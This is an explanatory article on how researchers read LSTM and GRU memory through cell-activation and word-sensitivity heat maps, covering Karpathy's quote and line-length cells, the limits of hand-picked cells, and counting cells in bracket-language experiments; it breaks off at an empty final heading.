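# Heat maps of recurrent network cell states and word sensitivity: what they show and what they cannot

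## Recurrent networks and the two kinds of map

A recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. In the mid-2010s, such networks were commonly used for speech recognition, translation and text modelling. Their memory was hard to interpret because training, not a human designer, determines what each number stands for. Two kinds of heat map became standard ways to examine these networks. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, coloured each character of a text by the value of one memory unit at that point. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, coloured each word of a sentence by how sensitive the network's output was to it.

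### Prediction and the plain recurrent update

The networks behind these maps did two different jobs. One was language modeling, which means predicting the next symbol. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model reads "Thanks for all the" and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, including "fish". A character-level model does the same with letters, digits and punctuation marks. For Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, Karpathy and colleagues used a vocabulary of 87 characters. This kind of training needs no annotation, since the text itself supplies the right answer at every step.

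The other task is sentiment classification. The network reads a whole sentence and then labels it positive or negative, or grades it on a finer scale. Li and colleagues trained their classifiers on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 sentences and a separate label for each of their 215,154 phrases. Because such a classifier produces its only output at the end, it has to keep any relevant information from the first word in memory until the last. A language model produces an output after every symbol, so its memory has to hold the information used for all of those outputs.

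At each step a plain recurrent network combines the current input x with the previous memory vector, the hidden state h_prev:

h = tanh(W h_prev + V x)

Here x is a vector that stands for the current symbol, and W and V are tables of weights that stay the same at every step. The function tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. Each number in h is called a unit. Another table of weights turns h into one score per possible output, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The equation sets no limit on how far back the memory reaches, so in principle h can hold information about the very first word, which a model with a fixed window of, say, five words cannot do.

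### Gradients and how far they reach

Training a language model means reducing its loss, a measure of error equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the symbol that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes by a very small amount. Training computes this rate for every weight and moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradients can also measure how fast an output changes when an input word changes, and the sensitivity map depends on this.

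Recurrence complicates the calculation because the hidden state at one step affects the output at that step and every later hidden state. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual solution, backpropagation through time, as two passes. The first runs forward through the sequence and saves each hidden state, and the second runs in reverse and adds up what each step contributed to the error.

The backward pass multiplies the signal by one factor per step. If each step passes back nine tenths of the signal, only about 0.00003 of it remains after a hundred steps, a problem called the vanishing gradient. If each step enlarges the signal by a tenth, a hundred steps multiply it nearly 14,000 times, a problem called the exploding gradient. Clipping the gradient at some maximum is a crude fix that works for exploding gradients, but vanishing gradients called for a different architecture.

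### The LSTM and its gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published that architecture, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, in 1997. It keeps two vectors where the plain network keeps one. The cell state c is the internal memory, and the hidden state h is what the network passes to its output and to the next step. In the form that Karpathy and colleagues used, the two updates are:

c = f × c_prev + i × g

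h = o × tanh(c)

The multiplications are done unit by unit. From here on, "cell" means one unit of the cell state. f, i and o are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of its old value the cell keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. The input gate i sets how much of the new value g, a number between −1 and 1, enters the cell. The output gate o sets how much of the cell's value passes into the hidden state.

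Suppose a cell tracks whether the text is inside round brackets, and its gates are always exactly 0 or 1. The cell state c starts at 0. At the opening bracket, i and g are both 1, so c becomes 1. Over the following characters, i is 0 and f is 1, so c stays at 1 until the bracket closes. At the closing bracket, f drops to 0 and c returns to 0. The hidden state h also depends on the output gate o. While c is 1, h is tanh(1), about 0.76, if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) explains that this arrangement lets a cell keep information that is irrelevant to the current output but may be relevant later.

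Straight quotation marks are a little harder, since the opening and closing marks look the same and the gates must depend on h_prev for whether a quotation is already open. Karpathy and colleagues still call it a simple exercise to write weights for such a cell by hand. They set out to test whether training on real text produces such weights.

The plus sign in the first equation helps with the vanishing gradient because the error signal, on the direct path back along the cell state, passes only through the forget gate, not through a table of weights or a tanh. The signal crosses a hundred steps intact if f is 1, but decays as before if f is 0.9. The 1997 design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to f = 1 throughout; the gate dates from 2000, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*,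 compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 experimental runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that its most critical components were the forget gate and the tanh in the second equation.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no separate cell state. It uses a single update gate z to control both how much of the old hidden state is erased and how much new content is written, so that h = (1 − z) × h_prev + z × a candidate value. A second gate, the reset gate, scales how much of the old hidden state enters the candidate.

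Even with its forget gates fully open, an LSTM learns only as far back as the backward pass runs. A full pass is impractical on long texts, so practitioners stop it after a fixed number of steps, which was 100 characters for Karpathy and colleagues. This truncated backpropagation limits the learning signal but not the network's memory. With a 100-character cut-off, an error at a closing bracket cannot adjust the weights based on an opening bracket 150 characters earlier. The forward pass can still carry information about that bracket across the whole distance if the network passes its state from one segment to the next. Karpathy and colleagues found cells that tracked stretches longer than their cut-off, and they suppose that these cells first developed on shorter ones.

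Transformers have largely replaced LSTMs in language modelling, partly because they train more efficiently, according to *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026). They give each position direct access to earlier ones through an operation called attention. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, report that a descendant of the LSTM outperforms transformers of up to 7 billion parameters at equal training compute, though they are among its developers. Recurrent memories are more common in state-space models, whose linear updates allow parallel training, and in hybrids with attention. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, made three in every four layers recurrent. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, count 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers in Qwen3.5-4B. Researchers are still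 working out what such a memory holds. When Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, carried over only the recurrent state from a context, two hybrids kept 70–80% of their accuracy at answering in the requested language but could not retrieve any stored values.

### One unit or many

The bracket cell above stands for exactly one property, and text coloured by its value would be easy to read. Networks need not store things that way. Suppose that a network tracks two properties, a (1 inside a quotation, 0 outside) and b (the same for brackets), and keeps them in two units:

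u1 = (a + b) / 2

u2 = (a − b) / 2

The two units together still hold all the information, since their sum is a and their difference is b. But text coloured by u1 has the same half-strength colour inside a quotation as inside a bracket, so a person looking through such maps might well dismiss the unit as meaningless. This is a distributed code, in which each property is spread over several units and a single unit helps represent several properties.

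Trained networks can behave like this. In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), one task required a network to take in a sequence and then output it repeatedly. The stored items overlapped in the hidden state and became easy to see only after a change of basis, which re-expresses the state in new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the original units.

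For networks trained on ordinary text, early evidence was mixed on whether individual units have distinct roles. Li and colleagues saw certain units marking negation and quantification in a manner they called "surprisingly localist", though their networks had only 60 units per layer and were built for sentiment analysis. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) found instead that each input word generally changes almost every unit of the hidden state, and that a single unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words.

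These findings conflict less than they seem to. A cell that tracks brackets may change slightly at every word and still distinguish text inside brackets from text outside them without error. In an LSTM, the hidden state also changes whenever the output gate does, even if the cell state stays the same. Changes throughout the hidden state are therefore good evidence against the idea that each word affects only a few units, but much weaker evidence against single cells that track single properties, which are the subject of the dispute over activation maps.

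### What each map colours, and an objection

To make an activation map, the researcher picks one memory cell, runs the network forward over a text and colours each character by the cell's value at that point. Karpathy and colleagues used tanh(c), with red for −1 and blue for +1. The procedure needs no gradients or labels. Because the colour comes from c rather than h, the map shows the stored value even when the output gate is shut. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) traces the practice to work that predates the LSTM. In 1991, Elman visualised the hidden units of a network trained on an artificial language and matched them to grammatical relations such as agreement.

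To make a sensitivity map, the researcher picks one output, such as the score for "negative", and runs the backward pass from there down to the word vectors. A word gets a strong colour if a tiny change in its vector would change the score a lot. Li and colleagues adapted the method from research on image classifiers. In their simplest example, "I hate the movie", the word "hate" stands out in all three kinds of network they trained. Because the gradient passes through the entire memory, the researcher doesn't have to choose a unit, but the map also doesn't show which units carried the effect.

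The two kinds of map can differ greatly, as the bracket cell shows. While its output gate is shut, an activation map colours the whole bracketed stretch blue, but the opening bracket has no effect on the current output through that cell.

In 2017, Ming and colleagues wrote that both maps "only provided an overall analysis" of recurrent networks and did not explore the hidden states in detail. They were presenting their own visual tool, so they had some reason to stress this gap. Taken literally, the criticism also fits the activation map badly, because that map shows one cell on one passage. Karpathy and colleagues had also charted how often the individual gates in their networks were near 0 or near 1.

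Elsewhere in the same paper, Ming and colleagues argue that existing techniques may select a few units that happen to be easy to interpret, while most of the interpretable information is distributed across the hidden state. A cell that turns blue inside quotations shows that such a cell exists, but not how many others someone looked at first or whether the network's predictions depend on this one. Ming and colleagues also argue that gradient methods give an overall interpretation of a prediction but are difficult to apply to intermediate hidden states, because the gradients there are very sensitive to the previous hidden state. A strong colour on "hate" therefore shows that the word affects the prediction, but not what in the hidden state connects the two.

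## Colouring text by the value of one memory cell

Once a network is trained, making an activation map takes little extra work. The researcher freezes the weights, feeds the network a text it was not trained on, and records tanh(c) for every cell after every character. This gives a table with one row per character and one column per cell. Colouring the text by the values in one column, from red (−1) to blue (+1), makes one map. The researcher does not switch off any cells or change their values, so the network runs as it normally would.

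Reading the maps takes longer. A network with 700 cells yields 700 maps of the same passage, and someone has to look through them all for colours that match something in the text. According to third-party notes on *RNNs & LSTMs*, a lecture Karpathy gave in Stanford's CS231n course in 2016, he and Johnson found their examples by going through the cells by hand; most cells looked random, and about 5% showed something interesting.

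The colour scale uses tanh(c) because c, the cell's value, has no fixed limit. Each step can raise c by as much as 1, so it can reach 3 or more. Tanh squeezes c into the range between -1 and 1, which hides some changes. If a cell falls from 3 to 2, its colour value drops only from 0.995 to 0.96, so a reader would hardly notice that the cell had lost a third of its stored value.

### A toy quote cell

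Suppose that a cell should stand at −1 in narration and at +1 in speech. Since straight opening and closing marks look the same, the cell has to change sign at every mark and keep its value everywhere else. In the update c = f × c_prev + i × g, the forget gate f can shrink the old value but cannot turn −1 into +1. The cell therefore has to erase what it holds and write the opposite:

| Point in the text | f | i | g | c | tanh(c) | Colour |
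|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narration | 1 | 0 | any value | −1 | −0.76 | red |
| Opening mark | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.76 | blue |
| Speech | 1 | 0 | any value | +1 | +0.76 | blue |
| Closing mark | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.76 | red |
| Narration again | 1 | 0 | any value | −1 | −0.76 | red |

The gates f and i need to depend only on whether the current character is a quotation mark. The new value g is harder to get right because it must have the opposite sign to the stored value, and the network computes it from the current character and h_prev, without access to c. If the output gate was open at the previous character, this cell's entry in h_prev is −0.76 in narration and +0.76 in speech. A weight of −5 from that entry to g then gives tanh(3.8), or 0.999, at an opening mark and −0.999 at a closing one. If the output gate was shut, the entry is 0, so g is also 0 and the quotation mark resets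 the cell to 0, unless another cell supplies the missing information.

A cell that only flips at each quotation mark would also get speeches of several paragraphs wrong. English typesetting usually puts an opening mark at the start of each paragraph of a speech and a closing mark only at the end. A two-paragraph speech therefore has three marks, so the cell would turn red halfway through the speech and blue for the narration after it. A trained network might use the paragraph break to avoid this mistake, but a map of an ordinary two-line exchange would look the same either way.

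### How long a value lasts

The table sets f to exactly 1 between the marks. In a real LSTM, f is the output of a sigmoid function, which is always greater than 0 and less than 1, so the cell loses a little of its value at every character. If the network writes nothing new into the cell, the share that remains after n characters is fⁿ. At f = 0.99 a cell keeps about 37% of its value after 100 characters and about 10% after 230. At f = 0.999 it keeps about 90% and 79%. The sigmoid gives 0.99 for an input of 4.6 and 0.999 for an input of 6.9, so a fairly modest change in the weights can make a cell's value last for a paragraph instead of fading within a few lines.

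A cell can also hold a value with a lower forget gate f if the network keeps refreshing it. If f = 0.9 and the network writes +0.1 at every character of speech and −0.1 at every character of narration, a cell at c = 1 stays at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1 for as long as the speech lasts. This works only if the network has information at each step that the speech is still going on, which its hidden state can provide. The forget gate therefore has to stay near 1 only in a cell that holds its value without being refreshed. A map of tanh(c) looks the same in both cases, so a researcher also has to record f to distinguish them.

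The leak is useful for some purposes. If a cell is set to 1 at each line break and f is 0.98, its value falls to 0.55 after 30 characters and to 0.24 after 70, so it can give a rough measure of position in the line.

### The cells found in trained networks

Karpathy and colleagues looked for such cells in networks trained on two texts. One was *War and Peace*, which has 3.26 million characters of almost plain English. The other was the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They shuffled its files and joined them into one file of 6.2 million characters of C code. They held back about 300,000 characters of each text for testing. They did not use the Penn Treebank or a 100-megabyte extract from Wikipedia, which earlier work on character models had used, because both mix ordinary language with markup.

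They trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with one, two or three layers, where each layer passes its hidden state as input to the next. The networks had from about 50,000 to 1.3 million parameters. A single-layer LSTM at these sizes has between 64 and 512 cells. Deeper networks had narrower layers to match parameter counts, and the largest three-layer LSTM works out at roughly 240 cells per layer, or some 700 in all. A second layer generally improved performance, while a third gave mixed results. LSTMs and GRUs performed about equally well and mostly much better than the plain networks, though at the smallest size on *War and Peace* the best plain network beat the best LSTM.

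The published maps come from the best LSTM on each text. In the *War and Peace* network, one cell's value starts high on each line and declines with every character until the next line break, much like the leaky cell above. Another cell turns on inside quotation marks. In the Linux network, Karpathy and colleagues found a cell that turns on inside the parentheses after an "if", cells that turn on inside strings or comments, and one that gets stronger as indentation increases. They wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had demonstrated such cells on real-world data before.

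The quote cell became the best-known example because it held its value for so long. Training gradients reached back only 100 characters, yet Karpathy and colleagues report that the cell held its value over about 230. It is not obvious which stretch they measured. Browne (2017), in *Redraw of Interpretable, long-range LSTM cells visualisation*, reproduced the passage, an exchange between Chichagov and Kutuzov, with simulated colours. There, the opening speech is only about 150 characters long, and the stretch of about 230 is the narration between that speech and the next.

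This matters because staying off can be much easier than staying on. A cell that settles at its "off" value when nothing happens needs no memory to stay there for 230 characters. Staying on through a speech requires the network to store the fact that a quotation mark has opened. If Browne has the right passage, the cautious reading is that the cell stored this fact for about 150 characters, which is still well beyond the reach of the training gradients.

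The toy cell also helps explain the result, because its rule is to keep the value until the next quotation mark, however far away that is. Weights trained to keep f near 1 on speeches of 80 characters will also keep it near 1 on longer speeches, though the stored value will fade somewhat if f is 0.99 and very little if it is 0.999.

### Gate saturation

If cells hold values by keeping their forget gates open, this should be visible across the whole test text. To check, Karpathy and colleagues measured how often each gate was below 0.1, which they called left-saturated, and how often it was above 0.9, which they called right-saturated. They plotted each gate as a point with these two fractions as its coordinates.

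Many forget gates were often above 0.9, and several almost always were. Cells whose forget gates stay that high come close to adding up whatever enters them. No forget gate stayed consistently below 0.1, so none of the cells worked entirely without memory. The output gates varied too, and no cell was always visible to the rest of the network or always hidden from it. This is at least compatible with the toy quote cell, which has to be visible just before each quotation mark.

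In the higher layers, the gates worked almost like switches, spending much of their time near 0 or near 1, while the first-layer gates mostly stayed in between. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all their models and said they struggled to explain it. Similarly, the first-layer reset gates in their GRU hardly ever rose above 0.9 and the update gates rarely fell below 0.1, which suggests that the layer made little use of its previous hidden state.

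These plots are better evidence than the maps in one respect, because they include every gate in the network, not only those of cells that someone found interesting. But the 0.9 threshold is loose. Gates at 0.91 and 0.999 both count as right-saturated, yet an unrefreshed cell with a gate at 0.91 loses about half its value in seven characters. So the plots show that many cells tend to keep their values rather than erase them, but not how many could carry a value through a speech of 150 characters. They also don't show what any of the cells store.

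### Checks on the network's predictions

A quote cell would be of little interest if the network predicted quotation marks no better than a model without memory. Karpathy and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram models, which predict the next character from counts of what followed the same few characters in the training text. Their longest, which they call the 20-gram model, used only the previous 20 characters.

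On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network that Karpathy and colleagues trained had a loss of 1.077, against 1.195 for the 20-gram model. These losses correspond to a typical probability of 34% for the correct character, against 30%. The 20-gram model's file took up 3 gigabytes, while their largest recurrent network took up 11 megabytes. The score of 1.077 belongs to a three-layer GRU, which has no separate cell state to colour, so the maps show cells from a different network, the best LSTM. It scored 1.082, a tiny difference given that they put the sampling error of each score at up to 0.004. For the Linux code, the comparison is between an LSTM at 0.84 and the 20-gram model at 0.889, though a GRU reached 0.829.

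Karpathy and colleagues call this weak evidence that the networks use information from more than 20 characters back. They call it weak because the smoothing method in their n-gram models was designed for words and may not suit characters. The evidence may also be weak because a recurrent network could beat the n-gram model by making better use of the last seven characters, without remembering anything from further back. In their results on *War and Peace*, the n-gram model reached 1.194 with seven characters of context and did no better with 20, probably because long strings rarely recur exactly in a text of that size.

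The paper's error analysis counts a character as an error if the model gave it a probability below one half. The best LSTM made about 140,000 errors on *War and Peace*, 42% of the test text. The best LSTM of the smallest size, which had 1/26 as many parameters, made about 184,000. Of the 44,000 errors that the larger network avoided, a model with no more than nine characters of context could also have avoided about 36,000. Most of the improvement from size therefore came from local predictions that did not need long-range memory.

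The ten characters on which the LSTM had its largest advantage on *War and Peace* included the carriage return, the space and the quotation mark, according to the charts in the workshop version of the paper. Karpathy and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Linux code, where the top ten included both braces, the closing parenthesis, the closing square bracket and the tab. The carriage return is the most informative case because it comes about every 70 characters, and a model limited to 20 characters usually cannot determine how long the current line has become. A cell whose value declines over the course of a line supplies that information.

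The result for quotation marks is harder to interpret because it averages over opening and closing marks, and only closing marks depend on an earlier mark. The same lists contain characters with no obvious long-range role, such as "@" in the code and the digits 7 and 8 in the novel.

### The closing brace

Karpathy and colleagues then tested the effect of distance more directly, using the pairs of braces that enclose blocks of code in C. Blocks can be nested, and the two braces of a pair may be tens or hundreds of characters apart. The researchers grouped the closing braces in the test text by their distance from the matching opening brace, then computed the average probability each model gave to the closing braces in each group.

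When the opening brace was at most 20 characters back, the LSTM did only slightly better than the 20-gram model. At greater distances, the 20-gram model's performance stayed roughly level because the opening brace was outside its context and its predictions depended only on the surrounding characters. The LSTM's advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

This is the best evidence in the paper that the network as a whole uses long-range information, and it also roughly limits how far that range extends. The benefit peaks at 60 characters, far short of the 230 in the quote example. The two figures are compatible because a quote cell needs only two values, while a network that tracks nested braces has to know how many are still open and judge when a block is likely to end. But the difference is a good reason not to treat the most impressive cell as typical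 of the network's memory.

The test covers only places where a closing brace came next, so a model that predicted closing braces too often would score well on it. The overall loss penalises this, and the LSTM's loss is also lower, so overprediction is unlikely to explain the whole effect. A full test would also report how much probability the model gave to closing braces where none came next.

Other failures suggest that these networks can hold a simple on-or-off fact more easily than they can recall content. Karpathy and colleagues give the example "Jon yelled at Mary but Mary couldn't hear him." If the LSTM failed to predict the letters of the first "Mary", it nearly always failed on the second in almost the same way, although the name had just appeared. In *War and Peace*, about 6% of all errors were in words that had occurred in the preceding text.

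The blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) describes a related failure. Karpathy and Johnson trained a network on the LaTeX source of an algebraic geometry book. The network sometimes generated text that opened a proof and then closed it as a lemma. It had retained that an environment was open, but not which kind. Such mistakes became less common in larger and better models.

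The paper also has some evidence on how long-range predictions develop. Early in training, the LSTM's predictions most resembled those of a small network that sees only one character, and later those of networks that see two, then three, then four. This fits the authors' guess that the quote cell first developed on short quotations, but it doesn't directly support it, because four characters is far fewer than 100 and the maps show only networks that have finished training.

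### Hand-picked cells

The claim that about 5% of cells are interpretable comes from Karpathy's blog post, not the paper. He writes there that a large portion of the cells do nothing interpretable and that "about 5%" have learned "quite interesting" algorithms. He doesn't say what made a cell count as interpretable or how many passages he looked at for each cell, so a reader can't tell whether anyone else would have agreed.

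It isn't clear how many cells the 5% refers to. CS231n gives 21,000 as the total for the network in the lecture, which is probably a slip for 2,100. The post describes three-layer LSTMs with about ten million parameters. A network of that size would have about 2,100 cells, while one with 21,000 would need close to a billion parameters. If the total is 2,100, 5% would be about a hundred cells, of which readers have seen a handful.

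Karpathy acknowledges much of this in the post. He first says that the colours show a "randomly chosen neuron", but then explains that he picked his four examples because he found them interesting or interpretable, and that many others aren't. He calls his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed. In several places he qualifies his readings of individual neurons with "might" or "perhaps".

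Those four examples come from a network trained on Wikipedia's source text. One neuron is active inside web addresses. Another is active inside the double square brackets that mark a link, but switches on only after the second bracket. A third changes steadily over the length of a link, and the last turns off sharply after the first "w" of "www". These maps colour the hidden state h, while the paper's maps colour tanh(c). Since h is o × tanh(c), a neuron that turns off at the end of a web address may have cleared its cell state or only closed its output gate, o. Maps of tanh(c) avoid this ambiguity because they leave out the output gate.

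Later accounts have tended to repeat the examples without the caveats. Georgia Tech course slides reuse the maps, but under the heading "Searching for interpretable cells", which describes the method accurately. Thomas (2025), in *Revisiting Karpathy's 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, calls it amazing that Karpathy managed to identify neurons that appear to handle particular things, but doesn't mention how Karpathy chose them.

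Whether the selection is a problem depends on the claim. The paper's central claim is that networks trained on real text contain interpretable cells. One good example is enough to establish that, however many cells someone looked through to find it. Selection is a serious problem for claims about the network in general, such as the claim that it stores its knowledge in interpretable cells or that a typical cell has an identifiable function.

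Searching through many cells also produces false finds. Suppose that on a short passage an ordinary cell has a one in a thousand chance of looking like a detector for a given property. Checking 700 cells for ten properties would then produce seven matches by luck, on average. The quote cell is unlikely to be one of these if, as reported, it switches at the quotation marks and holds steady between them. A cell that only tends to be bluer in one part of a passage is much weaker evidence of a real detector. Testing the chosen cell on new passages would help rule out chance matches.

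New passages can't show which of two properties a cell tracks if the two nearly always occur together. Karpathy and colleagues describe one Linux cell as growing stronger with indentation, while CS231n describes cells that respond to how deeply an expression is nested. In tidy code, deeper blocks are also further indented, so the same colours would fit either description. Badly indented code would show whether the cell follows the braces, which mark nesting, or the spaces. Similarly, a cell that seems to respond to the parentheses after an "if" might be responding to the comparisons they usually contain.

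A map of one chosen cell on one chosen passage establishes only that the cell's value varied with the property in that passage. The cell could look perfect on ordinary dialogue and go wrong elsewhere, as the two-paragraph speech shows, and only a count over many passages would give its failure rate. That count also needs a baseline, because if 70% of a novel is narration, a cell that stays red throughout will be right 70% of the time.

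The map also doesn't establish that the network uses the cell. The carriage-return result shows that the network predicts line endings well, and the map shows a cell that could help it do so. The link is plausible, but testing it would require ablating that cell, and no experiment in the paper tests it. Another cell might carry the same information and be the one the network uses for its predictions. Similarly, the quote cell's map would look the same if the network had a dozen near-copies of that cell, or if many cells that each look meaningless on their own also helped track quotes.

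## Artificial languages in which the correct memory is known

Nobody can list exactly what a network must remember to predict *War and Peace*, so readers of an activation map have to guess which property a cell might track. Artificial languages remove much of this guesswork because the experimenter writes the rules and therefore knows what a correct memory must contain after every symbol. A chart can then show that quantity beside the cell's value. Much of this work uses strings of brackets.

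### Three bracket languages

Dyck-1 consists of all balanced strings of one bracket type, such as (()()). Which brackets may come next depends only on the depth, the number of brackets still open. An opening bracket is always allowed, but a closing bracket is allowed only when the depth is above zero. A single counter that goes up by 1 at each opening bracket and down by 1 at each closing bracket is enough to track the depth.

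A string in a Shuffle language interleaves several Dyck-1 strings, each with its own bracket type. Shuffle-2 has round and square brackets and includes the string ([)], because the round and square brackets each balance separately. Recognizing a Shuffle language requires one counter per bracket type, so Shuffle-6 requires six.

Dyck-2 has the same symbols as Shuffle-2 but requires proper nesting, which rules out ([)]. Two counters no longer suffice because they hold the same values after ([ and after [(, one open bracket of each type. The next bracket to close must be square in the first case and round in the second. Ten open brackets of two types can stand in 1,024 orders, but two counters have only 11 possible pairs of values for them. The network therefore has to store the order of the open brackets. The usual device for this is a stack, a list that gains an item at the end with each opening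 bracket and loses its last item with each closing one.

### Counting with one cell

An LSTM can count in a single cell if the forget and input gates stay at 1 and the new value g is +1 at an opening bracket and −1 at a closing one. The update then just adds or subtracts 1. For the string (()()), it gives:

| Symbol | ( | ( | ) | ( | ) | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
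| c | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| tanh(c) | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 |

This is easier to build than the toy quote cell because opening and closing brackets are different symbols, so g can depend on the current symbol alone.

Tanh compresses large values, so the colours in the last row hide most of the count. Depths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0.762, 0.964, 0.995 and 0.9993. On a scale with 256 shades between −1 and 1, the step from 3 to 4 is smaller than one shade. A perfect counter would look like a switch that stays on inside nested brackets, and depth 3 would look the same as depth 30. A cell that counts in smaller steps, such as 0.25 per bracket, is easier to read because the same four depths become 0.245, 0.462, 0.635 and 0.762.

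The same limit applies to the rest of the network, which receives o × tanh(c) rather than c. It can easily distinguish zero from non-zero, which is all that Dyck-1 requires. But Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, note that an LSTM cannot reliably compare two large counts through tanh.

### Why a GRU cannot count the same way

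That paper's main result is that LSTMs can count without bound, while GRUs and plain tanh networks cannot. The result applies to networks that take one step per symbol and store numbers with limited precision, as real ones do. LSTMs can count using the construction above. In a GRU, the new hidden state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate value between −1 and 1, so it always stays in that range.

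Equal steps are also hard to produce inside the range. Suppose a GRU's update gate is always 0.1, and the candidate is +1 at an opening bracket and −1 at a closing one. Three opening brackets take the state from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. Three closing brackets then take it to 0.144, 0.030 and −0.073, so it does not return to zero even though the brackets balance. The gates could compensate by changing with the current count, but they would need precise intermediate values, while the LSTM counter only needs gates at their limits. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that finite-precision GRUs are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states.

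Even an LSTM cannot count without bound in practice. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 has no effect once the count reaches about 16.8 million. In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) make the stricter assumption that each unit has a fixed number of bits, which means no recurrent network can count forever. The practical difference is that an LSTM has room for millions of equal steps.

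Weiss and colleagues also trained ten-unit networks on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to n = 256, while the GRU made mistakes from n = 39, well inside its training range. Plots of the states showed clear counting cells in the LSTM but nothing as easy to read in the GRU.

Besides counting, a network may need to track parity, which is whether the number of marks so far is odd or even. The toy quote cell does this by flipping at every mark. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) tested both skills in xLSTM, a recent descendant of the LSTM. A version without fully recurrent layers reached 89% on the a-and-b task at length 2,048 but failed every task that, like parity, requires tracking a state. Adding those layers made parity perfect at every tested length but somewhat reduced accuracy on the longest counts.

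### Counting cells in trained networks

Theory shows only that suitable weights exist. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, tested whether training finds them in all three kinds of bracket language. After each symbol, the network had to mark every symbol that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every answer was right. The training sets had 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 symbols, or 30,000 for Shuffle-6. One test set of 5,000 new strings covered the same lengths and another covered lengths of 52 to 100. The networks had at most eight units, partly to prevent memorisation and partly to make their states easy to plot. The median accuracies over ten runs, in per cent, were:

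| Language | Units | LSTM, short strings | LSTM, long strings | GRU, long strings | Plain network, long strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 84.38 | 7.19 |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 100 | 99.35 | 93.12 | 2.75 |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 100 | 98.14 | 85.14 | 0.15 |
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 31.29 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The GRU scores are consistent with the theory, which rules out unlimited counting but not counting to the modest depths found in strings of 100 symbols.

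Suzgun and colleagues then plotted the cell states of successful LSTMs as lines, which avoids the problem with the colour scale. In a Shuffle-6 network, six of the eight cells ran parallel to the depths of the six bracket types. The match is demanding because the six depths rise and fall separately, so a cell that followed the length of the string, for example, would not fit any of them. Some units did count length, much like the line-length cell in the *War and Peace* network.

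The most convincing case is the smallest network, an LSTM with one unit that also learned Dyck-1. Its cell value went up at each opening bracket and down at each closing one. Because that cell is the network's entire memory, the network can't be using a second copy of the count stored elsewhere or spreading the count over other units, both of which are possible with eight units.

### Counters that drift

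Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can perform unbounded counting, but their longest strings had only 100 symbols. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the Dyck-1 experiment with ten one-unit LSTMs and added 100 strings of 1,000 symbols. None of the LSTMs got any of these strings right, and their first mistake came on average at about symbol 917. In a brief inspection, El-Naggar and colleagues found few networks with any gates at their limits.

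A tiny leak can cause such failures. If f is 0.9999 and the string has 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, the cell reaches about 488 instead of 500, then hits zero after about 476 closing brackets, 24 too early. Most of the LSTMs that El-Naggar and colleagues tested on a string of this form failed shortly before the end.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, compared a trained LSTM with one built by hand for the a-and-b language. The hand-built network had three units, with weights large enough to hold its gates at their limits, and it was right for every n up to the test maximum of 1,500. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best had seen strings up to n = 21 and was right up to n = 72, but at n = 73 it accepted a string that was one b short. The plot of its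 memory shows that this happened because the cell that counts doesn't get all the way to 73 and dips below zero just before the string ends. The two networks had almost identical training losses, so fixing this error would have barely changed the loss that ordinary training minimizes.

These errors are good evidence for the counter interpretation because a leaky counter would make them. They also show that training produced only an approximate counter that works over a limited range. LSTMs are still relatively good at counting. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) found that traditional recurrent networks extend a count beyond their training range more readily than most modern recurrent designs.

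### Plots of a network that fails

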